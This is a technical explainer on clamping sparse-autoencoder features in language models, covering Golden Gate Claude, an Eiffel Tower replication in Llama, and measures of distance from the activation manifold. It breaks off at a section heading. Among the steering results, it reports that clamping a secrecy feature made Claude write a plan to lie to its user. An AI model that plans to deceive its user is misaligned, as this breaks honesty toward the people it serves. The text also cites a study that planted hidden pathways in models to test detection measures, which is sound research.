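# Clamping features in language models, and why pushing activations off the data manifold degrades output

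## Background: activations, features and steering

Clamping changes what a large language model writes without changing its weights or prompt. A researcher picks one of the model's features (a pattern of numbers inside the network that tends to accompany some concept, such as a particular bridge) and holds that feature at a chosen value as the model runs, whatever the text is about. Clamping is a form of steering, which means altering a model's internal numbers partway through the computation. Moderate settings shift the subject or tone of the output. High settings also make the model repeat phrases, drift into incoherence or get plain facts wrong. The usual explanation is that a strong push takes the network into internal states that ordinary text would almost never produce, outside a region known as the activation manifold, and that the later layers process such states unreliably.

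### One token through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Most current language models are transformers. To process the last token of "The bridge is painted", a transformer first looks up the embedding for "painted", which is a vector (a list of numbers). The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer updates by adding its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of this structure.

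Layers come in pairs. An attention layer brings in information from the streams of other tokens, so that the stream at "painted" can pick up that the thing in question is a bridge. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", an ordinary feed-forward network) then works on each token's vector separately. Both kinds take a normalised copy of the stream, compute something from it and add the result back. If $h$ is the stream before a layer and $F$ is the layer's computation, the stream afterwards is

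$$h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h)).$$

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at every depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the outputs so far. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model draws the next token from them, appends it to the text and runs again.

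The additive structure makes steering possible. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there until a later layer removes it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that a few neurons and attention heads do this. So if a researcher adds a vector at layer 15, it is still present at layer 30 by default, and every layer in between receives it as part of its input.

Normalisation complicates this. Many current models use the version that Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed. It divides every entry of the vector by the vector's root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned gain $g_i$:

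$$\mathrm{norm}(h)_i = \frac{h_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2}.$$

Multiplying $h$ by ten multiplies its root mean square by ten, so dividing one by the other gives the same result. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, and has the same property.) Before the gains are applied, every normalised vector lies on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{n}$. A layer's input therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream but not on its length. Elhage and colleagues could leave normalisation out of their analysis by treating it as a variable scaling factor, but an analysis of steering has to include it, because pushing the activations changes that factor.

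### Activations and their length

An activation is the vector that a model holds at one layer for one token; unless stated otherwise, it is the residual stream at that point. Its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is the activation norm. The norm is the natural scale for measuring an intervention, and it varies greatly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured it in three small open models at the layer where they steered. The mean over prompt tokens was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, 772 in Gemma-2-2B-it and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen, the mean over generated tokens was lower, at about 840.

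Adding a vector of length 10, perpendicular to the activation, turns the activation by about 16 degrees in the Llama model but only about a third of a degree in Qwen. After normalisation, the next layer in Qwen receives almost exactly the same input as it would have without the added vector. A coefficient of 10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the activation norm at that layer.

### Concepts as directions

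Steering also depends on directions having meanings. The idea is older than transformers. Researchers working with word embeddings noticed that the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", lands close to the vector for "queen". The general version is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), broke the hypothesis into two properties:

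- *Addition.* Concepts combine by adding their vectors. If a passage concerns a bridge and is in French, its activation contains a bridge vector plus a French vector.
- *Scaling.* The intensity of a concept is the length along its direction. A longer bridge vector stands for more of the same concept.

Together, these two properties describe an activation as a weighted sum, $h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ and $a_i$ is its intensity. An earlier definition also included the idea that each concept occupies a single line, which Olah separated from these properties. A concept could spread over a plane or a larger subspace and still have both properties.

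A researcher who adds a bridge vector to an activation assumes that this adds the concept of a bridge to what the activation already represents. Doubling the coefficient to make the concept twice as strong also assumes that the concept's strength scales with the coefficient.

Researchers dispute how far the hypothesis holds, partly because they mean different things by it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects the evidence. Studies have found linear directions for many features, including the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places. Other studies found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles, and numbers arranged along a spiral. These cases contradict the strong claim that all features are linear directions. The weaker claim that some are is almost unfalsifiable, since any counterexample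 can be counted as one of the features that aren't. Lee and colleagues conclude that the question only makes sense for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. They also distinguish between whether a linear formula can read a concept from an activation and whether the model uses that direction to produce its output. Steering depends on the second, which the first does not establish.

Scaling seems the more likely of the two properties to fail when the push is large. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes "value-coding" features, in which the position along a direction stores a quantity such as the cosine of an angle. Doubling a stored cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which belongs to a different angle, and doubling it again gives 1.6, which is not the cosine of any angle. Lengthening the vector therefore changes the stored value instead of strengthening the feature, and beyond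 some length the value is invalid.

### Sparse autoencoders

Finding useful directions is hard because a model seems to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is possible because a space of several thousand dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and a model can use all of them as long as only a few are active at once. Looking at the entries of the activation vector one by one will not recover these directions.

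A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production model of the AI company Anthropic. They first multiplied all activations by one constant, so that the average squared norm equalled the number of dimensions. The encoder then computes a strength for each feature $i$ from the activation $x$:

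$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. The decoder rebuilds the activation from these strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the activation when it is active, and $b$ is a learned constant vector. Training minimises the average of two terms:

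$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The reconstruction term penalises the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. The sparsity term penalises every active feature in proportion to its contribution, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could make the sparsity term tiny by shrinking every $f_i(x)$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Since only the product $f_i(x)\lVert d_i\rVert$ matters, Templeton and colleagues use it as the feature's strength.

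Their dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, but label the features afterwards, based on the texts that activate them most. One feature in the largest dictionary responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, both in images and in text in several languages, and more weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. A feature's maximum, the highest strength it reaches on a large sample of text, serves as another unit for steering.

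The rebuilt activation is not the original. Each activation splits into what the dictionary captures and a remainder:

$$x = \hat{x} + e(x).$$

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error $e(x)$. Variance is proportional to squared length, so at 35% the error vector would be about 0.6 times as long as the activation's typical distance from the average activation. A researcher who replaced $x$ with $\hat{x}$ would discard this error before any steering. The dictionaries also lack features for some concepts the model knows. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They add that several broader features together can stand in for a missing one.

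### Steering

The simplest kind of steering adds one vector to the activation, at one layer, for every token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Most of the work in steering is choosing the vector $v$. A common method, the difference of means, is to run the model on sentences that express a concept and on others that do not, average each group's activations at the chosen layer, and subtract the second average from the first. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds directions for concepts such as Paris this way, comparing sentences that mention the concept with a neutral baseline. The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups share, such as being grammatical English, but it keeps accidental differences. If the Paris sentences all happen to be about holidays, the vector will also partly represent holidays.

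The decoder direction of an SAE feature whose label matches the target concept can serve as a steering vector, without any paired sentences. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen scale such directions to length one and add them at every position of the prompt and generated text. Clamping uses the same directions but sets the feature's total strength to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. Anthropic used clamping in its 2024 public demonstration, Golden Gate Claude.

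In most experiments, adding the vector works best in the middle layers, but the mathematical arguments for linear representations apply only to the final layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

The coefficient $\alpha$ has the same trouble with units as any other length in activation space. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went up to 1,000 on Qwen and stopped at 10 on Llama, yet as fractions of the mean norm on their prompts these are about 0.63 and 0.29. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore multiplies a unit vector $\hat{v}$ by the norm of the activation it is about to change:

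$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v}.$$

An $\alpha$ of 0.3 then means a push 30% as long as the activation, at any layer of any model. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the same quantity after the intervention, as $\rho = \lVert h' - h \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, which also works for methods that do more than add a vector. In its experiments on switching the output language, many of the settings that worked had a fairly small $\rho$, and unstable or degenerate text was more common when $\rho$ was large.

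The same thing happens within a single feature. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered a feature in Gemma for which the texts that activated it most strongly were disclaimers about being an AI. At a coefficient of −200, about a quarter of the mean norm, every answer to their introspective questions used a collective "we" voice, compared with about 6% without steering. The answers still read normally, and their word variety was 98% of the usual level. At −400, word variety fell to 36%.

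Pushing activations a short way along a direction changes the topic or voice of the output, but pushing them further along the same direction makes the text incoherent. If the effect scaled with the size of the push, a larger push would only strengthen the change, without making the sentences worse.

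## What clamping a feature does

A clamp fixes the strength that a feature ends up with, so the distance it moves an activation depends on how strong the feature already was. Templeton and colleagues apply it at the layer where they trained the SAE, in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on the activation $x$. This gives the strength of every feature, including $f$, the strength of the one to clamp.
2. Subtract the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ from $x$ and keep the difference, the error $e(x)$.
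3. Replace $f$ with a chosen constant $c$, leave every other strength alone, and decode.
4. Add the error back, and run the remaining layers on the result.

Replacing $f$ with $c$ changes the decoder's output from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + (c - f)\,d$, where $d$ is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error back then gives

$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f)\,d + e(x) = x + (c - f)\,d.$$

The edit takes only the direction $d$ and the reading $f$ from the SAE, so whatever the SAE fails to capture still reaches the later layers. Templeton and colleagues repeat the edit at every token position. The constant can be negative, even though the encoder never outputs a negative strength. In that case, the edit subtracts a multiple of the decoder direction.

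The word "clamping" suggests a little more control than the formula gives. If a researcher ran the encoder again on $x'$, the feature would read

$$w \cdot x + b + (c - f)\, w \cdot d.$$

After clamping, the feature's new reading is exactly $c$ if the feature was already on and $w \cdot d = 1$, but usually not otherwise. The readings of other features also shift, by $(c - f)$ times the overlap between their encoder weights and $d$. Most of these overlaps are small, but the shifts grow in proportion to $c - f$.

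### How clamping differs from similar edits

Suppose activations had only three entries and the feature's decoder direction were $(1, 0, 0)$. At one token the activation is $(3, 4, 1)$. The SAE rebuilds it as $(2, 4, 0)$ with the feature at strength 2, which leaves an error of $(1, 0, 1)$. At another token the activation is $(1, 4, 1)$ and the feature is off. The SAE rebuilds it as $(0, 4, 0)$, which leaves the same error.

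| Edit | Formula | Feature at 2 | Feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Clamp to 8 | $x + (8 - f)\,d$ | (9, 4, 1) | (9, 4, 1) |
| Add 8 | $x + 8d$ | (11, 4, 1) | (9, 4, 1) |
| Multiply by 4 | $x + 3f\,d$ | (9, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Set to zero | $x - f\,d$ | (1, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Clamp to 8 and drop the error | $\hat{x} + (8 - f)\,d$ | (8, 4, 0) | (8, 4, 0) |

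Clamping and adding give the same result where the feature is off. Where it is on, adding increases its existing strength by the full amount, which moves the activation further out than clamping does. Clamping also removes the difference in this feature between the two tokens, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish which token was about the concept. If the feature is already above $c$, clamping weakens it, which adding a positive amount never does.

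Multiplying the feature's activation has no effect on the second token, where the activation is zero. Multiplying can therefore make a model write more about a bridge that the text already mentions, but it can't make the model add a bridge to a recipe.

Ablating a feature means clamping it to zero ($c = 0$), which researchers do to measure what the feature contributes. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a passage in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". They ablated the active features one by one and compared the model's scores for "sad" and "happy". The two features that mattered most for "sad" were one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

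The edit in the last row of the table changes the activation even when $c = f$, because it drops the error. Someone who steers this way and then sees worse text cannot tell how much of the damage came from clamping the feature.

### Units of steering strength

Researchers report the size of a clamp as a raw coefficient $c$, as a multiple $m$ of the feature's maximum $f_{\max}$, or as a fraction $r$ of the activation norm. If $d$ has length one and the feature starts at zero, then

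$$m = \frac{c}{f_{\max}}, \qquad r = \frac{c}{\lVert x \rVert} = m \cdot \frac{f_{\max}}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

Converting a multiple of a feature's maximum into a fraction of the activation norm requires the ratio of the maximum to the norm. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) steered a feature with a maximum of 4.77 at a layer where the norm was about 15, a ratio of about 0.32. A coefficient of 8.5 was 1.8 times the maximum and about 57% of the norm.

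A feature's maximum, like the activation norm, can differ greatly from one model to another. The worked example in *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI* uses a coefficient of 240 on a feature for dogs in the small open model Gemma-2-2B. That is 28 times Louapre's 8.5, but the dog feature's maximum is 125.39, so the two coefficients are almost the same when each is divided by its feature's maximum (1.9 and 1.8).

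A multiple of the maximum shows how far the feature is outside its usual range, though a larger sample of text may contain a higher maximum. Two features in the same layer, both clamped to five times their maximum, can receive pushes of very different lengths. A fraction of the norm shows how much of the next layer's input the push makes up. Both units overstate a clamp's push wherever the feature was already active, because the clamp changes the activation by $c - f$, not $c$.

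### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known example of clamping comes from the steering experiments that Templeton and colleagues published with their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on May 21, 2024. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model described itself as the bridge.

Later that week Anthropic put a steered version of the model on its website for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, lists some typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic said the model had no hidden prompt telling it to play a bridge and no extra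 training, and warned that it might behave in unexpected or jarring ways. The announcement doesn't give a clamp value for this version; the figure of 10 comes from the experiment in the paper.

Other features in the paper needed other values, all in multiples of their own maximum:

- At 2, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas changed how the model handled a request to forget a word. Without steering, the model claimed to have forgotten it. With the clamp, it revealed the word and explained that it cannot actually forget information.
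- At 5, a feature for transit infrastructure made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not, and one for secrecy made it write out a plan to lie to the user.
- At 20, a feature for hatred and slurs made the model alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.
- At −2, a feature for dialogue and assistants made the model drop its assistant manner and answer more like a person.

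Templeton and colleagues mostly tried values between −10 and 10. At around ±100 the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

Interesting results usually required clamping the feature to values it had never reached in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because a clamp changes only one feature. Ordinary text about the bridge would also activate several related features, so a single feature may have to be abnormally strong to have the same effect as the whole group. If so, a successful clamp makes the activation unusual both because one feature is too high and because the features that usually accompany it are missing.

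But wrong output is not always a sign of damage. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to errors in computer code, from misspelled variable names to division by zero. Clamping it to a large positive value on correct code made the model invent an error message. Clamping it to a large negative value on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have printed without the bug. Both outputs are false, but they are coherent and follow from what the feature represents, unlike a repeated token, which has no connection to the concept.

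Steering with directions from other methods also degrades output when the push is too large. For seven features that had steered the model successfully, Templeton and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors, each from a handful of examples, and tuned the coefficients by hand. The output was nonsense when the coefficient was too large and did not change meaningfully when it was too small. Two of the vectors steered about as well as the features, but the researchers found no useful coefficient for the other five. The comparison favours features because all seven cases came from successful feature experiments, and the researchers add that vectors built from more data might do as well or better.

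### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Anthropic never released Claude's weights or its SAEs, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment. In November 2025, David Louapre, at the AI company Hugging Face, published an attempt to do the same with the Eiffel Tower in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The SAEs came from Neuronpedia, a website where researchers share them and visitors can steer models in the browser. Layer 15 of the model's 32 had one clear feature for the Eiffel Tower, number 21576. It was active on about 0.007% of tokens, most strongly on the last token of "Eiffel" in travel writing.

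The decoder direction does not directly push the model towards the word "Eiffel". Neuronpedia also lists the tokens whose scores would rise most if the direction were applied directly to the unembedding. They include "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage", and their scores would all rise only slightly. Any mention of the Eiffel Tower in the steered output therefore depends on what the layers after layer 15 compute from the changed activation.

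Finding a usable coefficient by hand was harder than Golden Gate Claude had made it look. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", the model answered as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it gave a sensible answer that clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11, but 8 had no obvious effect beyond perhaps a hint of French food and culture, so neither coefficient suited both prompts.

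To search more systematically, Louapre borrowed a scoring method from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods. A second language model, GPT-OSS, gives each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2:

- The concept score rates how well the answer includes the Eiffel Tower.
- The instruction score rates whether it is a reasonable response to the request.
- The fluency score rates how well it reads.

The harmonic mean combines the three marks:

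$$H = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3},$$

and counts as zero if any mark is zero. An ordinary average would have picked the unsteered model as the best one, since it scores nearly full marks on two of the three. Louapre also tracked cheaper measures, including the share of three-word sequences that repeat earlier ones.

The first experiment varied the coefficient from 0 to about 15, with 50 prompts at each value. Below 5, the output was almost the same as without steering. Between 5 and 10, the concept score rose, while the instruction and fluency scores fell rather abruptly around 7 to 9. Above 10, the concept score fell as well, because the model stopped writing about the tower and produced strings such as "E E E E". Fluency and instruction following dropped to zero. The most useful setting was 8.5, within the range where the text begins to fail.

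Louapre then tested 8.5 on 400 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The comparison was an unsteered copy of the model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer.

| | Steered at 8.5 | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Concept score | 1.03 | higher |
| Instruction score | 1.35 | higher |
| Fluency score | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.44 | 1.67 |

The average harmonic mean is 0.44, whereas applying the formula to the other three averages (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78) gives 1.00. It is lower because Louapre calculated it for each answer before averaging. Any answer without a zero has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so an average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one score. Many answers left the tower out or failed as answers, and a minority were acceptable or good.

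Some of the lost fluency comes from the task rather than the steering. An answer about spreadsheets reads oddly if it mentions the Eiffel Tower, whether the model was prompted or steered to do so. The prompted model scored 1.55 on fluency even though its internal states came from ordinary text processing, while the unsteered model without the instruction scored close to 2. The further drop from 1.55 to 0.78 is a better estimate of steering's effect, and much of it was repetition. About 27% of three-word sequences in the steered answers were repeats, and the correlation between repetition and fluency across the first experiment was −0.90.

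### Attempts to improve the steering

Louapre next clamped the feature at 8.5 instead of adding that value. The concept score and the share of answers containing the word "Eiffel" both rose, and the other scores did not get worse. AxBench, however, had found that adding worked better on Gemma models, and neither result accounts for the difference.

The formula shows that clamping and adding a fixed amount differ only when the feature is already active. The feature is off on almost all ordinary text, so at first the two methods do the same thing. Steering at layer 15 affects only later layers, so it can change the feature's activation on later tokens only through the words the model writes. Once those words include "Eiffel Tower", the feature turns on. If its activation reaches the maximum of 4.77, adding 8.5 raises it to 13.3, well into the range that produced gibberish in the first experiment,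 whereas clamping keeps it at 8.5.

Preventing such peaks should help fluency most, but the concept score improved instead. Louapre therefore suggests a second mechanism, in which other features may suppress an overactive Eiffel Tower feature and clamping may keep it active despite them. He proposes looking for these suppressors in answers that contain a claim to be the Eiffel Tower followed by a denial. The idea is untested, and it fits the SAE formula poorly. If suppression before layer 15 switches the feature off, then $f = 0$, and clamping is the same as adding. If suppression happens after layer 15, a clamp at layer 15 can't prevent it. A clamp that measured the activation's component along $d$, which can be negative, would counteract earlier suppression more strongly, but that is a slightly different operation.

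Changing how the model picks its words also helped. Louapre lowered the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 1.0 to 0.5, and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Repetition fell and fluency clearly rose, without harm to the concept or instruction scores. Because both settings changed together, the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The clamp stayed the same, so the incoherence depends at least partly on how repeated tokens reinforce one another during generation, not only on how far the clamp moves a single activation. AxBench had left out the penalty on the grounds that it doesn't resemble normal use.

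Louapre's last attempt was to steer several features at once. The reasoning, close to that of Templeton and colleagues, was that activating one Eiffel Tower feature without the others might create a pattern that never occurred in training. Louapre found 19 such features across the seven layers with available SAEs, and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Eight coefficients have too many combinations to test them all, so Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next setting to test.

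With either two or eight features, fluency and instruction following improved somewhat, the concept score fell slightly, and the harmonic mean was only marginally better than with one feature. Louapre gives two possible reasons for the small gain. The scores were noisy, so the search may have missed the best settings. Or the features may duplicate one another; those at layers 15 and 19, for example, respond most strongly to several of the same passages.

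This result is only weak evidence against the missing-companions explanation, because Louapre kept only features that referred unambiguously to the Eiffel Tower. The discarded features, for Paris, towers and famous landmarks in general, are the ones that would normally be active alongside them. An experiment that raised all these features together, in the proportions found in real text about the tower, would test the explanation more directly.

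### The gap between the two models

Llama broke down at much lower multiples than Claude did. Converting Louapre's settings into all three units shows how large the difference is:

| Raw coefficient | Multiple of maximum | Fraction of norm | Output in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | Nearly the same as unsteered |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | 0.57 | Best overall score |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Gibberish on one prompt, good on another |
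| 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 | Almost always gibberish above this |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 | Far beyond the breaking point |

The last row is the multiple that Templeton and colleagues used for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. In Llama, it would mean adding a vector more than three times as long as the activation. Louapre, who summarises Anthropic's range as 5 to 10 times the maximum, finds it unclear how Claude could stay coherent at such values. Templeton and colleagues also used lower multiples, and their conflict feature worked at 2, close to Louapre's best setting. But they clamped the bridge feature at 10 and the hatred feature at 20, far above any multiple at which Llama stayed coherent.

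Part of the gap could come from measuring clamps in multiples of a feature's maximum. That maximum was about a third of the activation norm in Llama, but the ratio could be different in Claude. If the bridge feature's maximum were only 5% of the norm, then 10 times the maximum would be half the norm, which would match the result in Llama. Anthropic published its clamps as multiples of the maximum and kept the model's size secret, so outsiders can't convert them to fractions of the norm. Louapre also suggests that a much larger model may tolerate more steering, or that Anthropic may have chosen an unusually suitable feature, but tests neither possibility.

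## What the activation manifold is, and how large clamps leave it

The activation manifold is the region of activation space where activations from ordinary text concentrate. An activation is off-manifold if ordinary text would almost never produce it. But steering researchers use "manifold" for at least three different things, and a clamp can push an activation out of one while keeping it inside another.

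### Three meanings of "manifold"

Strictly defined, the manifold is the set of activations that some text can produce. This set is finite because a model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Activation space is continuous, so nearly all of it is unreachable from text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering with random or difference-of-means vectors produces an unreachable activation with probability one. Even if someone builds a vector that produces a reachable activation at one token, the steered run's activation at the next token is unreachable.

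The theorem holds for any push larger than zero, so it can't explain why strong steering damages text and weak steering doesn't. Adding 0.001 to 7, for example, gives a number that is no longer whole but is still very close to 7. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to reachable ones, but one of their experiments provides limited evidence. In three small models, they searched the vocabulary for tokens that would reproduce a given series of activations. The search recovered the prompts from unsteered activations but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. The nearest token was still usually the one in the prompt, even at high coefficients, so steering had moved the activations without turning them into those of a different prompt.

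More loosely, the activation manifold is the region where a model's activations are likely to fall. An activation that no text produces exactly still belongs to this region if text often produces activations close to it. The region depends on the text used to define it, so novels and computer code would give different regions. The usual explanation of degraded output requires that an activation can leave the manifold by degrees, which is possible with this region but not with the reachable set.

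In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat under enough magnification and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a sphere. Language models may not contain such a space. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the embeddings of four open models by counting how many tokens lie within a radius $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions, the count grows roughly as $r^d$, so plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of $r$ gives a roughly straight line with slope $d$. In all four models, the slope changed abruptly around some tokens, so the embeddings there either do not form a smooth surface or curve very sharply. The test covers only the embeddings, which are the input to the first layer, so the results don't establish the shape of activations in the middle layers, where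 most steering takes place.

Of the three, the high-probability region matters most for clamping. It doesn't have to be smooth, although methods that steer along a fitted curve assume that at least part of it is.

### A definition with probabilities

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, give a definition that does not depend on any particular shape. For a layer $l$, they assume that there is a low-dimensional set $M_l$ such that

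$$\Pr_{x \sim X_{\text{stable}}}\big[\, d(h_l(x), M_l) \le \varepsilon \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $x$ is drawn from the inputs that the model handles stably, $h_l(x)$ is its activation at layer $l$, and $d$ is the distance from that activation to the nearest point of $M_l$. If $\varepsilon$ were 2 and $\delta$ were 0.05, at least 95% of such activations would lie within 2 of $M_l$. Xu and colleagues also assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it is from $M_l$.

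Without the words "low-dimensional", the whole activation space would satisfy the definition, because it contains every activation. Even with those words, the definition requires only that natural activations lie near $M_l$, not that every point near $M_l$ resembles a natural activation. If $M_l$ were an infinite flat plane, a researcher could push an activation a thousand units along it, far beyond anything text produces, and the activation would still count as on-manifold. So $M_l$ must also be bounded and fit the data closely.

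The definition is also circular if "stably handled" means that the model writes well on those inputs, because good output is part of what the manifold is supposed to explain. Testing the explanation requires fitting the region to activations alone and measuring output quality separately. Xu and colleagues present the manifold as an assumption, and say that it may not hold for extremely large or highly diverse models.

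### Measuring the distance of one activation

Nobody knows the exact shape of $M_l$, so researchers use a sample of natural activations to estimate how far an activation is from it. The easiest check is to compare norms. An activation with a much larger norm than any in the sample is unusual, but one with an ordinary norm can still point in a direction that text never produces.

Mahalanobis distance takes direction into account. If $\mu$ is the average of the sample and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, the distance of $x$ is

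$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x - \mu)}.$$

The formula in effect measures distance in standard deviations. A step of 5 is half a standard deviation along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, but ten standard deviations along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance is the same for both steps.

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance to decide how far to push activations. The method first uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the directions along which the sample varies most, because in thousands of dimensions distances become less informative and estimating a distribution takes far too many samples. It then sets the boundary at the 95th percentile of the distances, so about 5% of the natural activations that define the region fall outside it. The drawback of using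 PCA is that a push along a discarded direction no longer changes the measured distance.

Those discarded directions can also be used to measure the residual, which is the length of the part of an activation outside the main components. Another option is to measure the distance to the nearest natural activation in the sample.

A small example shows how these measures can give different results. Suppose activations have three entries, and the natural ones form a circle of radius 10 around the origin in the plane of the first two entries. The third entry is noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

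| Activation | Norm | Mahalanobis | Residual outside the plane | Nearest natural activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the circle, (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 1.4 | 0 | about 0 |
| Off the plane, (10, 0, 3) | 10.4 | 30 | 3 | about 3 |
| Too far out, (30, 0, 0) | 30 | 4.2 | 0 | about 20 |
| Centre of the circle, (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | about 10 |

The norm barely changes for the activation off the plane, and the residual is zero for the activation that is three times too long. Mahalanobis distance fits a single oval cloud to the data, so it gives the centre of the circle the most typical score, even though no text produces an activation near it.

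The nearest-neighbour distance gets all three cases right here, but it needs a dense sample, which is impractical to collect in thousands of dimensions. Natural activations are also far apart. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) reports an average distance of about 82 between two activations in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. An activation that steering moves by 20 is therefore still much closer to its starting point than to a typical other activation.

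A generative model could in principle learn a region of any shape. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations. A diffusion model learns to recover data from noisy copies, and its loss measures its error. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high loss could identify unusual activations, as it does for unusual images, but leave this for future work. Their models also process each token separately, so the models can't detect whether an activation fits the surrounding text.

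A good distance measure would also pick out the departures that change how the model works, but simple measures do this poorly. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four pretrained models. These pathways were inactive on all benchmark prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed a later layer's input out of its natural range. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify the interventions that had produced the intended answer only because of a planted pathway. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, to score how well each measure separated these interventions from the other successful ones.

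On a task about the pronouns "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour distance and a local version of the PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because the interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that did not. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on any task. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring 0.82 in one GPT-2 setting and 0.32 in one with Qwen2.5-7B. Because the pathways were artificial, the scores don't measure how often interventions rely on such pathways in ordinary models, but they show that a small distance doesn't guarantee normal processing.

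### How a clamp leaves the region

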